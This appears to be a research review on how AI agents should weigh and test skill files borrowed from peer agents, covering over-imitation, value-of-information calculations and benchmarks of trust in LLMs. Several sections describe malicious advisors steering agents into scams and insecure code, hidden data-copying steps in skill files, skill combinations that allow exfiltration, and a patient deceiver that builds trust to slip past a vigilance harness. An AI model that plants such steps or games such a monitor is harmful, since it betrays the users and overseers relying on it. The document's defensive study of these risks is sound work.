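An agent that has found a competent source still has to decide how closely to follow it. Even skilled demonstrators include useless steps, and *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* lists habit, error and inexperience with the object as reasons.

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four with a puzzle box. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top, then put it into a hole in the front and pulled out a reward. The top hole was useless because a barrier beneath it blocked the stick. One version of the box was opaque and the other was clear, which made the barrier visible. Each chimpanzee and child tried both versions. The table shows the median share of stick insertions that went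 into the useless hole.

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, but the children kept it. Tennie (2010) doubts that the chimpanzees were copying actions even with the opaque box, since they naturally poke sticks into holes and may have learned only where to poke.

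Later researchers called the children's behavior over-imitation. Adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* adds that researchers have found over-imitation across cultures but not in other apes.

One explanation for copying useless steps is causal confusion, in which people assume that whatever a demonstrator does on purpose must be necessary. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which children copied a useless step less often when the demonstrator used a different tool for it, perhaps because a shared tool makes the step look like part of the work. But children are not confused about every useless step. Horner and Whiten mention an experiment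 in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after a wrong action, and three-year-olds left that action out.

People may also copy a useless step for social reasons, either because they take it for a convention, like clinking glasses, or because they want to be like the demonstrator. In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying her. She left the room during the main study to weaken that motive, but the children still copied her. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and were not interacting with the demonstrator, which is hard to explain by social motives alone.

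The remaining explanation is that when causes are hidden, it may be prudent to copy everything first and drop steps later, as experience shows which ones matter. Horner and Whiten's children did not drop the useless step between their first three attempts and their last three, so any refinement must be slow, at least when the full routine keeps working. More than one explanation can also be true at once. The children in the dual-process study copied friendly and unfriendly models equally, but preferred the friendly ones once they knew the task had more than one solution.

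For an agent, prudence is the best of these reasons. If running a step carries a penalty of 0.1 and leaving out a necessary step carries a penalty of 9, the agent should keep any step with more than about a 1% chance of being necessary. But this calculation assumes that unnecessary steps are harmless, and a step in a skill file that seems to do nothing may do harm, for example by copying the customer table.

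### Actions, goals and causes

Horner and Whiten distinguish imitation, in which the learner copies the demonstrator's actions, from emulation, in which the learner reproduces the result in its own way. Knowing why each action contributes to the result goes beyond both.

An agent that copies actions runs the peer's twelve commands in sequence. An agent that copies the goal tries to split the table without losing any orders, but chooses its own commands. An agent that understands the causes knows that dropping the indexes speeds up copying because the database no longer has to update them for every record. It can therefore skip that step on a small table, where rebuilding the indexes would take more time than dropping them saves.

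An agent that copies a peer's actions keeps safeguards that nobody explained, but it also brings the peer's twenty-minute lock to a company that takes orders all night. If it copies only the goal, it drops the lock but may also drop a safeguard. To tell the lock from a safeguard, the agent needs some knowledge of causes, though it need not be deep. In follow-up tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would not, and avoided a rake with a clear barrier in its way. Knowing that the tool must touch the food is enough to work out that the top hole is useless.

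The form of a method affects how much an agent can learn about causes. A file that gives a true reason for every step is like the clear box, while a script that the agent runs without reading is like the opaque one. The chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the useless step with the opaque one. Similarly, an agent that has read a script closely once can use what it learned on later runs, as long as nobody has changed the script.

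## When is it worth testing a method before adopting it?

The database agent can read the peer's file, verify its signature and examine the peer's record, and still not be sure that the migration works. It can learn more by trying the method where a failure would do little harm. But a trial takes time and computation, and it may miss a serious fault.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a trial costs c, passes every sound method and catches an unsound one with probability d. The agent adopts the method if it passes and otherwise keeps its old one. With p again the probability that the method is sound, b the gain if it is and L the loss if it is not, testing first is worth

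p × b − (1 − p)(1 − d) × L − c

The middle term is the expected loss from unsound methods that pass the test. If the agent is 80% sure the migration is sound, and b = 1, L = 9 and c = 0.2, its options compare as follows.

| Choice | Worth if the trial catches 90% of unsound methods | Worth if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt untested | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, adopt after a pass | 0.42 | −0.66 |

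The agent should not adopt the method untested, because its 80% confidence in the method is below the 90% threshold for adoption. A pass on the better trial raises that confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%, which is above the threshold. But if someone deliberately hid the fault, for example in a step that runs only on live systems, the same trial might catch it only 30% of the time. A pass would then raise the agent's confidence to only 85%, and the agent should still refuse the method. With these payoffs, a trial is worth running only if it catches more than two thirds of unsound methods.

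An agent that is nearly certain a method works should skip the trial too. With d at 0.9, testing first is the best choice when p is between about 0.58 and 0.975. The agent should refuse the method below that range and adopt it without testing above it, where the losses a trial prevents are too small to justify running it.

Some sound methods also fail real trials, perhaps because the test copy lacks a setting that the live system has. If a quarter of sound methods failed, testing first would be worth 0.22 instead of 0.42.

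### Tests that cannot change the decision

When the trial catches only 30% of unsound methods, the agent should refuse the migration whether the trial passes or fails. The agent would lose 0.2 by running the trial, without changing its decision. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A test has no such value if every possible result leads to the same choice, even if the agent would learn a lot about the method.

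Two tests can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone. Suppose each test costs 0.1 and independently catches half of unsound methods. Passing one test raises the agent's confidence that the method is sound from 80% to 89%, just short of the threshold for adopting it. Passing both raises it to 94%. Running the first test, then the second if the method passes, is worth about 0.16.

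Higher stakes justify testing only up to a point. With p at 0.8 and d at 0.9, the agent should adopt the method untested if L is below about 1.1, test it first if L is between 1.1 and 30, and refuse it without testing if L is higher, because the faults the test misses would then do too much damage. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for agents that act on stored facts. Only a perfect test stays worth running however high the stakes, and only if it uses few enough resources. The paper also introduces a gate that runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does. The gate spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action in the main test.

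### Do language models test when they should?

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) measured how well models make such choices. They wrote 324 scenarios in 23 categories of joint work, such as delegating jobs and weighing conflicting advice. In each, a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on, check, help or do without an imperfect partner. The instructions include every probability and cost, so Chu and Huang could calculate the optimal policy exactly. They worked backwards from the last decision, adding each action's immediate cost to the expected cost of acting optimally afterwards.

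One scenario has three jobs, the first and last of type X and the middle one of type Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type, independently. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's chance of being good at X to 50%. A failure on the last job costs 12, while a backup that guarantees success costs 3.5. If the first job succeeded, the partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last one, so delegating costs 3.18 on average, less than the backup. If the first job failed, that chance is 51% and delegating costs 5.88 on average, so the model should choose the backup. The result of the type Y job should not affect this choice.

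In 74 scenarios, the model had two partners, one of which might later be replaced, and could begin by paying to test one of them. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these scenarios and a mistake in the other 32.

| Model | Scenarios handled optimally throughout | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
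| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have lowered later costs. Others could have, but by less than the fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save 0.046 on average. All but one of the 108 tests examined the partner that was certain to stay, so their results would remain valid, but they weren't worth the fee.

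The first column partly reflects formatting, because an unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as an error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 82 of its 972 decisions this way, but it ranked second when Chu and Huang measured the excess cost of the decisions it did make.

Some models that overpaid for tests also overlooked information available from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more than the cheapest one but revealed more about a partner. For example, a model could reserve routes from two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837, or follow one adviser's route at 1.860. Reserving both showed only whether at least one route worked, and over all three decisions it cost 9.28, compared with 8.68 for following one. Sonnet took the cheaper first step in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku took it in all of them. Yet in all seven matching scenarios that offered the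 information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought it. An agent that thinks of testing a method only as a separate purchase may similarly miss the chance to learn by trying it on a small, low-stakes job.

Models could also adjust to evidence in the right direction but go too far. In one case, the best choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. When models could pay to improve a partner, several chose the one with more room to improve even when the other mattered more to the final result.

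Chu and Huang then gave the models the correct probabilities of the partner's hidden abilities in 24 scenarios, so the models only had to choose actions. Qwen acted optimally throughout 20 scenarios, up from 12, but it also gave fewer unusable answers. Of the 39 decisions where it gave valid answers both times after the same history, only two improved. The other six models changed by at most two scenarios, and Sol got one fewer right. Haiku corrected six errors but made five new ones. Wrong beliefs about the partner therefore explain only part of the errors. A real adopter also has to estimate p, d and L, so the problem is probably harder in practice than in the benchmark.

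### What a trial can consist of

The easiest test is to read the steps and ask what each would do. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that careful reading helps an agent choose between skills. For each of 23 tasks, a language model ranked five marketplace skills by relevance. It then listed the operations the task required and scored how well each skill supported them. Agents that used the first choice after this scoring solved 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more of the tasks than agents that used the original first choice, depending on the model. The researchers developed the scoring after seeing results on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on others.

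What the reader looks for also matters. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a procedure in which an agent looks for evidence against a proposed action and acts only if it finds none. The database agent could likewise look for any step that might lose an order. But reading a script can't reveal what it will download when it runs or how it will behave on unusual data.

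An agent learns more by running the method on an isolated copy of the database. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes several systems that store a skill only after it passes tests in an isolated environment. When live resources are unavailable, *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) uses synthetic data to check that a skill accepts the right inputs and gives stable outputs, but this does not test the whole job.

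A trial on a copy usually misses rare faults. If a migration fails on one database in 100, twenty test runs on different databases have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and the agent would need 230 runs for a 90% chance. The trial can also miss harm that appears only later or only when other people are using the system. Orphaned records may cause no trouble until the accounts close at the end of the month, and a twenty-minute lock that would stop sales on the live database has no visible effect on a copy that customers don't use.

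The agent can also compare the new method with its own on held-out cases, which neither method was developed on. This shows whether the new method works and whether it is better than the current one. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) describes a small-scale version, which runs an agent with and without a candidate skill on up to four tasks and keeps the skill if the estimated benefit is positive. With only four tasks, luck can easily decide the result. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each task with or without the skill, the useless skill would still come out ahead in 36% of such comparisons.

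*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) estimates that a registry would need 56 hidden test cases to certify a typical helpful skill. In simulations, repeating a standard statistical test after every case and stopping at the first good result admitted useless skills 20% to 34.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Comparing new runs with an out-of-date baseline admitted them at least 65% of the time, so the agent should run the old and new methods during the same period. In live tests, the paper's more careful procedure admitted a placebo skill because its presence did raise the pass rate, so such a comparison can show that having the file helps but not that its advice is the reason.

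Counting successes can also hide large changes in what an agent does. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared runs with and without skills on 49 software tasks. The average pass rate rose by only 0.34 points, but the agents' behavior diverged 696 times. Counting only completed migrations would not reveal an extra step that copied the customer table.

Finally, the agent can use the method on real work with narrow permissions. It might start with one small table and no network access, then allow more as results come in. This mainly lowers L, because a hidden fault can affect less. It also gives the agent time to catch delayed faults, if it keeps checking. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes systems that repeat their tests as a skill library ages, or that admit each skill provisionally and remove it if performance declines.

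Permissions that are safe for each method alone may be unsafe in combination. If one skill may read files and another may contact outside servers, an agent with both can send files out. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, found 651 skills on the ClawHub marketplace that passed individual inspection. A scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs as risky combinations, and an audit of 200 flagged combinations suggested that about 18% of the flags were valid. When the team asked models to download and run a program, one complied in every trial and another refused. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the skills did not cause it. The audit therefore measures what combinations make possible, and whether harm follows still depends on the model.

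### Do borrowed skill files help at all?

Comparing agents with and without skills also shows how much an adopter can expect to gain. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills that people selected for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Gains by subject ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science. Compact skills added 19 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7.

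On 13 tasks, the average pass rate fell when agents used skills. Some of these skills prescribed needlessly heavy procedures or replaced the agent's better default approach. However, *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalyzed 8,769 of the benchmark's public trials and found no task with a statistically significant loss. It also traced 17% of the total gain to quirks in grading and task definitions. Excluding these lowered the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points, which is still substantial.

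The same skill can help one agent and hurt another. Cheng and colleagues ran the SkillsBench tasks on nine combinations of model and software, and on 37% of tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. They ran each condition only three times, so chance probably explains some of these reversals. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved an exam-scheduling task in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the runs that timed out, it spent its time debugging the mathematical method the skills recommended. GPT-5.5, with the same software and skills, solved the task every time, once by switching to a simpler method. *Skill Transfer* (2026) addresses this problem by rewriting skills that work for strong agents so that weaker ones can use them.

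SkillsBench supplied skills that closely matched its tasks, whereas the database agent found its file by searching. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made the benchmark more realistic in stages, using a collection of 34,198 public skills.

| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Selected for the task, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
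| Selected for the task, with loading left to the agent | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with distracting skills | 43.5% |
| Found by searching a collection that included the selected skills | 40.1% |
| Found by searching a collection without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did slightly worse in the last search condition than with no skills. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) also found wide variation among 98 public software skills, from a gain of 17.7 points to a loss of 17.0. The harmful skills led agents to follow the skill's template over the task's explicit instructions. Chettupalli and Dingari report that 92 of the 98 had no significant effect. *SkillAudit* (2026) found gains of 5 to 40 points across categories of popular skills, but it built its tasks around each skill, so it couldn't detect a poor fit between skill and task.

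Agent-written skills have a mixed record. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills before starting did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than agents with no skills. But *Skill∞* (2026) reports that automatically optimized skills reached a pass rate of 60.7% on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4% for human-selected skills and 45.5% with no skills.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had models write skills from records of agents' earlier runs. The skills improved results in 75% of the combinations they tried and worsened them in 25%. On simulated household tasks, 47% of combinations got worse. The best performers did not always write the best skills. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on spreadsheet tasks without skills, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote helped the least on average across the models that used them, including GPT-5.4 itself.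 A peer's success at migrations is therefore better evidence that it can do migrations than that its migration file is good.

A method's usefulness also depends on whether the runs it was drawn from succeeded. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on three benchmarks with skills written from five earlier runs. Skills based only on successful runs beat having no skill in all six comparisons, and skills based only on failures did worse than no skill in all six. Failed runs may be worth studying, but they are a poor basis for a method on their own.

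Even a good skill can do harm when applied to different work, which researchers call negative transfer. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for handling PDF files improved results by 6.2 to 11.7 points in the job role it was developed for but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another. *EconSkills* (2026) found that agents looking up economic data did worse with skills than without them when no skill matched the task. Loading the whole skill library at once cut their overall success rate from 28.1% to 11.4%. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) found that skills for parts of a task could help with other tasks, while skills for whole tasks did harm. The database agent may therefore gain more from copying how the peer handles indexes than from copying its entire migration.

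## How can an agent judge what the source wants?

A source with a record of competent work can still deliberately hide harm in a method, and a successful trial may not reveal it. The database agent therefore also needs evidence of the source's intent.

### Epistemic vigilance

People face the same problem when they listen to one another. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for dealing with it. Listeners normally benefit from a message only if it is true and relevant, while speakers benefit if it has the effect they want, whether or not it is true. These interests often overlap but rarely coincide exactly, so believing everything is risky.

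Listeners can judge a claim by its source, its content or both. A reliable source is competent and benevolent, but may be so only on some topics or toward some audiences. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can be trusted about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Similarly, a peer agent may give honest advice about indexes but biased advice about which paid backup service to use.

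Listeners check a message's content by comparing it with what they already believe. Understanding the message brings related beliefs to mind, so they tend to notice contradictions without searching for them. Suppose the database agent believes that a migration has no reason to contact an outside server, but the peer's file includes a step that contacts one. The agent then has to doubt either the file or its own belief, whichever it was less sure of.

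Vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, which people do without fear partly because everyone watches casually for the occasional careless or aggressive walker. This monitoring takes little effort until something looks wrong.

An agent reading a skill file has to judge what the source wants from what the source recommends and what the source would gain, because it can't see the source's face or hear its voice. Those cues would seldom help anyway, since people are bad at detecting lies from nonverbal signs, even with training and even when the liars are three years old.

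### Are people trusting by default?

Philosophers from Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century to Tyler Burge more recently have held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further and argued that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards. His participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star". After each statement, a signal told them whether it was true or false. When he distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true.

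Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to the participants what a Monishna was, so they had no reason to spend effort on doubt. Other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Also, if people became vigilant only when circumstances called for it, they would already need some vigilance to recognize those circumstances.

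The philosopher Kourken Michaelian later questioned the basic claims of this account. Sperber (2013) replied, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, that listeners' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty. If so, a trusting listener resembles the copiers in Rogers's model, who benefit from others' work. An agent that installs skills without checking them may do well while most other agents check theirs, but if all agents stopped checking, hostile publishers would have less reason to hold back.

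### Inferring knowledge and helpfulness together

A source may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it doesn't want the learner to know. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modeled a learner that weighs both explanations while also working out the right answer. Let s be the right answer, k whether the source is knowledgeable, h whether it is helpful, and a the answer it gives. By Bayes' rule,

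P(s, k, h | a) ∝ P(a | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last three terms are the learner's beliefs beforehand. The first is the chance that a source of that kind would give that answer. To calculate it, the model assumes that the source forms a belief b and then decides what to say:

P(a | s, k, h) = sum over all b of P(a | b, h) × P(b | k, s)

A knowledgeable source always believes the right answer, and an ignorant one is equally likely to believe any possible answer. A helpful source tends to say what will lead the learner to share its belief, while an unhelpful one tends to say something else.

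A learner that already knows the right answer can judge a source by checking what it says against that answer. If the learner instead knows whether the source is honest, it can use that to work out the answer. In an experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a candy. The experimenter warned the child that the puppet always lied, and the puppet then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, but three-year-olds still believed the puppet.

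Across four studies, the model's predictions correlated with four-year-olds' choices at 0.82. These children behaved as if a stranger had a 0.6 probability of being helpful. For three-year-olds, the best-fitting value was 0.9, and they held to it more firmly. The younger children may therefore be able to reason about lies but start out too sure that people mean well. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the three-year-olds may instead not have understood the word "liar". In a later analysis of a wider age range, Eaves found that children's reasoning about intent clearly developed, while their reasoning about knowledge did not change appreciably.

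### Two bad recommendations

Suppose the database agent starts where the three-year-olds did, with a 0.9 probability that its peer is helpful. A helpful source recommends a bad action 10% of the time, by mistake, and a hostile source does so 80% of the time. After one bad recommendation, the probability that the peer is helpful is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.17

or about 0.53. A second bad recommendation lowers it to about 0.12. Each bad recommendation divides the odds of helpfulness by 8, while each good one multiplies them by only 4.5. The starting point also matters. An agent that began at 0.6 would have fallen to 0.16 after the first bad recommendation.

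A well-meaning but incompetent peer could have produced the same record. Suppose the 0.9 probability that the peer is helpful splits into 0.8 for helpful and competent and 0.1 for helpful but incompetent. If incompetent sources also give bad recommendations 80% of the time, then after two bad recommendations the probabilities of incompetence and hostility are both 0.47. They remain equal after any number of further errors, so an agent cannot tell incompetence from hostility by counting errors.

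An agent can judge what a source wants by checking whether its errors tend to benefit it. Some bad recommendations benefit the source, for example by giving it access to the customer table, while others only waste time or lose records. If, say, a third of an honest source's mistakes happen to benefit it, compared with 90% of a hostile source's bad recommendations, then each error that benefits the source is evidence that it is hostile.

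| What the agent knows about the two bad recommendations | Helpful and competent | Helpful but incompetent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there were two | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Both benefited the source | 1% | 12% | 87% |
| Neither benefited the source | 11% | 87% | 2% |

Evidence that a source is competent can make its errors more suspicious. If the peer's own company checks for orphaned records but the published file leaves that check out, the peer probably didn't omit it through ignorance. Ruling out incompetence raises the probability of hostility in the first row from 47% to 89%.

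*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) found that people pick up on such patterns. The study showed 123 adults endorsements from four imaginary news stations. In each round, five experts from one station each endorsed a blue or a green policy. The participant gave a judgment and then learned which policy was better. One station's experts were right 75% of the time, another's 50% and another's 25%. The fourth station favored blue, so its experts were right 90% of the time when blue was better but only 50% when green was. After 28 rounds with each station, participants gave little weight to the one that was right half the time. On average, they treated endorsements from the station that was usually wrong as evidence for the other policy.

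But they started by assuming the stations were somewhat helpful, and most did not fully notice the fourth station's slant. Another 111 people never learned for certain which policy was better and had to judge from a second panel that sometimes erred. The station that was usually wrong at first misled them into doing worse than chance, and on average they did not detect the slant at all.

The slanted station most closely resembles a peer with something to sell. When three of its five experts endorsed blue, there was an 81% chance that green was the better policy, because a station that strongly favors blue would usually have shown more support for it if blue had been better. Even people who had received full feedback were nearly undecided here. Similarly, lukewarm praise for a tool from the company that makes it may be a reason to avoid the tool.

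### The patient deceiver

These calculations assume that a hostile source always behaves the same way. Shafto and colleagues note that they modeled only an informant who always lies, whereas a real one may sometimes tell the truth to deceive. Suppose the peer makes five good recommendations on small jobs, then a bad one on the live database. The good ones raise the odds that it is helpful from 9 to 1 to about 16,600 to 1. Updating the odds again after the bad one still leaves the probability that it is helpful above 99.9%.

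The tally fails because it counts each good recommendation as something a hostile source would rarely give. A patient deceiver, such as a publisher that builds a reputation in order to exploit it, gives good recommendations on small jobs as often as a helpful source does, so an agent can't use those recommendations to tell the two apart.

Suppose the agent starts with a 90% probability that the peer is helpful, 8% that it is an ordinary hostile source and 2% that it is a patient deceiver. A long run of good small jobs nearly eliminates the ordinary hostile source, but a patient deceiver would also do those jobs well, so its probability is still about 2.2% after a thousand of them. If betrayal would leak a customer list, a loss of 41 against a gain of 1, the agent must be 97.6% sure that the method is sound. The peer's record can make the agent at most 97.8% sure that the peer is helpful,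 so even a small doubt about provenance, competence or fit would put it below that threshold.

To do better, the agent needs evidence that a patient deceiver would find hard to supply, or a way to limit what the deceiver could gain. It would learn more by tracing where each step sends the company's data than by seeing ten more small successes.

### Do language models notice motives?

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discount what a speaker says when the speaker has a reason to mislead. In one experiment, two copies of a model estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots an image contained. One copy then saw a number from the other and could revise its estimate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved less toward the number when the other copy gave it as advice than when they had secretly seen that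 copy's answer. They also moved less when the copies were competing than when they were cooperating. People show the same tendencies.

Another experiment used recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. The 16 speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned by recommending the option. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rational listener that assumes a speaker tries to maximize

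λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × the speaker's reward

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. They asked each model how far it trusted each speaker and how attractive each payment was, then calculated how much the recommendation should sway a rational listener with those views. The models' actual judgments correlated with this prediction at 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

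The most realistic experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three of the large models rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Their correlations with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even with this sentence, the models were usually less consistent on the longest transcripts than on the shortest.

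These low correlations show only that the models' product ratings hardly followed from their own views of the channel and its payment, not that the models believed the advertisements. The models may have been responding to something the benchmark leaves out, such as how much the channel knew about the product. The models are also old by now. But a skill file is more like a sponsored video than like a short scenario that states each speaker's payment, because it seldom states its author's motive and contains much else to read.

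### Bad advice that models could recognize

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in three settings. In Web Navigation, an agent had to follow links to a safe download of a video game without landing on a page with a virus. In Online Commerce, it had to choose the best of four listings for an item while avoiding a scam. In Code Merging, it had to choose among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which fixed an existing security flaw. The others left the flaw in place or introduced new ones. The websites, listings and scams were real.

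A separate model, GPT-5, was the advisor. It had access to the best choice and wrote a sentence or two for or against it, depending on whether its instructions made it helpful or malicious. The agent's instructions described the advice only as what another player thought the agent should do. The table gives average success rates for six models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

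| Setting | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation (4 tasks) | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online Commerce (10 tasks) | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code Merging (10 tasks) | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In Online Commerce, models with a malicious advisor did slightly worse than the 25% expected from random choice. A model's unaided performance did not reliably predict how well it resisted bad advice. Opus solved three of the four web tasks unaided and none with a malicious advisor, but lost only 10 points in Code Merging. With so few tasks, such differences between models could easily be due to chance. The evidence that malicious advice lowers success overall is stronger, because the drop appeared in all 18 combinations of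 model and setting.

The malicious advice could sound cautious. One message warned that the correct link looked like bait for pirated software and recommended another link that resembled "a vetted catalog entry". So a source that talks about safety may not be trying to keep the adopter safe.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (works completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, and every model rated the helpful ones clearly higher. The researchers conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but didn't, because they trusted the advisor too readily.

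That reading is plausible, but the answer format may have contributed. The agents had to reply with a single letter or number, so the format did not require them to assess the advice first. The averages also do not show how often a model followed a recommendation it had rated as harmful. Under either explanation, it makes sense to have an agent evaluate a recommended action separately before it decides.

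### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues built this evaluation into a harness, software that surrounds a model and controls its input. The harness sends three separate queries. The first extracts the recommended action from the advice. The second omits the advisor's argument and asks for a rating of that action, which gives the value v between −1 and 1. The third asks what the agent would do without advice.

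The harness also keeps a running estimate, λ, of how helpful the advisor is, starting at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the recommendation if the advisor is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if it is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives

P = λ(1 + v) / (λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v))

The harness moves λ only part of the way toward P:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

With α set to 0.5, a rating near zero hardly changes λ, and even an extreme rating moves it only halfway. Finally, the harness scores the agent's own choice at τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds unaided, and the advised action at λ. If the two actions differ, it follows the advice only when λ is greater than τ. For example, a first recommendation rated −0.5 lowers λ to about 0.44, so an agent with a τ of 0.7 keeps its own choice.

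For comparison, the researchers simply warned the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and told it to follow the recommendation only if it seemed correct.

| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered most of the performance lost to malicious advice. Its advantage over the warning was largest in Code Merging, where it raised success by 22.5 points and the warning raised it by less than one. But both lost much of the benefit of helpful advice, and the harness generated more text per action than the warning.

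Much of the harness's protection comes from ignoring the advisor. A single recommendation can only move λ to between 0.25 and 0.75, so an agent with a τ of 0.7 rejects a first recommendation that differs from its own choice unless it rates the recommendation above about 0.89. Its success rate therefore stays close to the unadvised 71.2% whether the advisor is helpful or malicious. With a τ of 0.2, the harness accepted every recommendation in Online Commerce and Code Merging, scoring 0% with malicious advice and 100% with helpful advice.

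On these averages, the harness is the best policy only if about 61% to 68% of advisors are helpful. An agent would succeed more often by ignoring all advice if fewer are helpful, and by reading the advice without protection if more are. This comparison treats all failures as equally bad. If following malicious advice does more damage than an ordinary mistake, as it could on a live database, the harness is preferable to no protection over a wider range of helpful shares. The boundaries are also rough, because 24 tasks are too few to establish differences of a few points.

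A malicious advisor can still get past the harness by giving good advice first. Three recommendations rated 0.9 raise λ to 0.90. If the advisor then makes a harmful recommendation that the harness rates at −0.5, λ falls only to 0.86, and an agent with a τ of 0.7 still follows it. The agent would reject the recommendation only if the harness rated it below about −0.85. The experiments did not test this, because each advisor was either helpful or malicious throughout.

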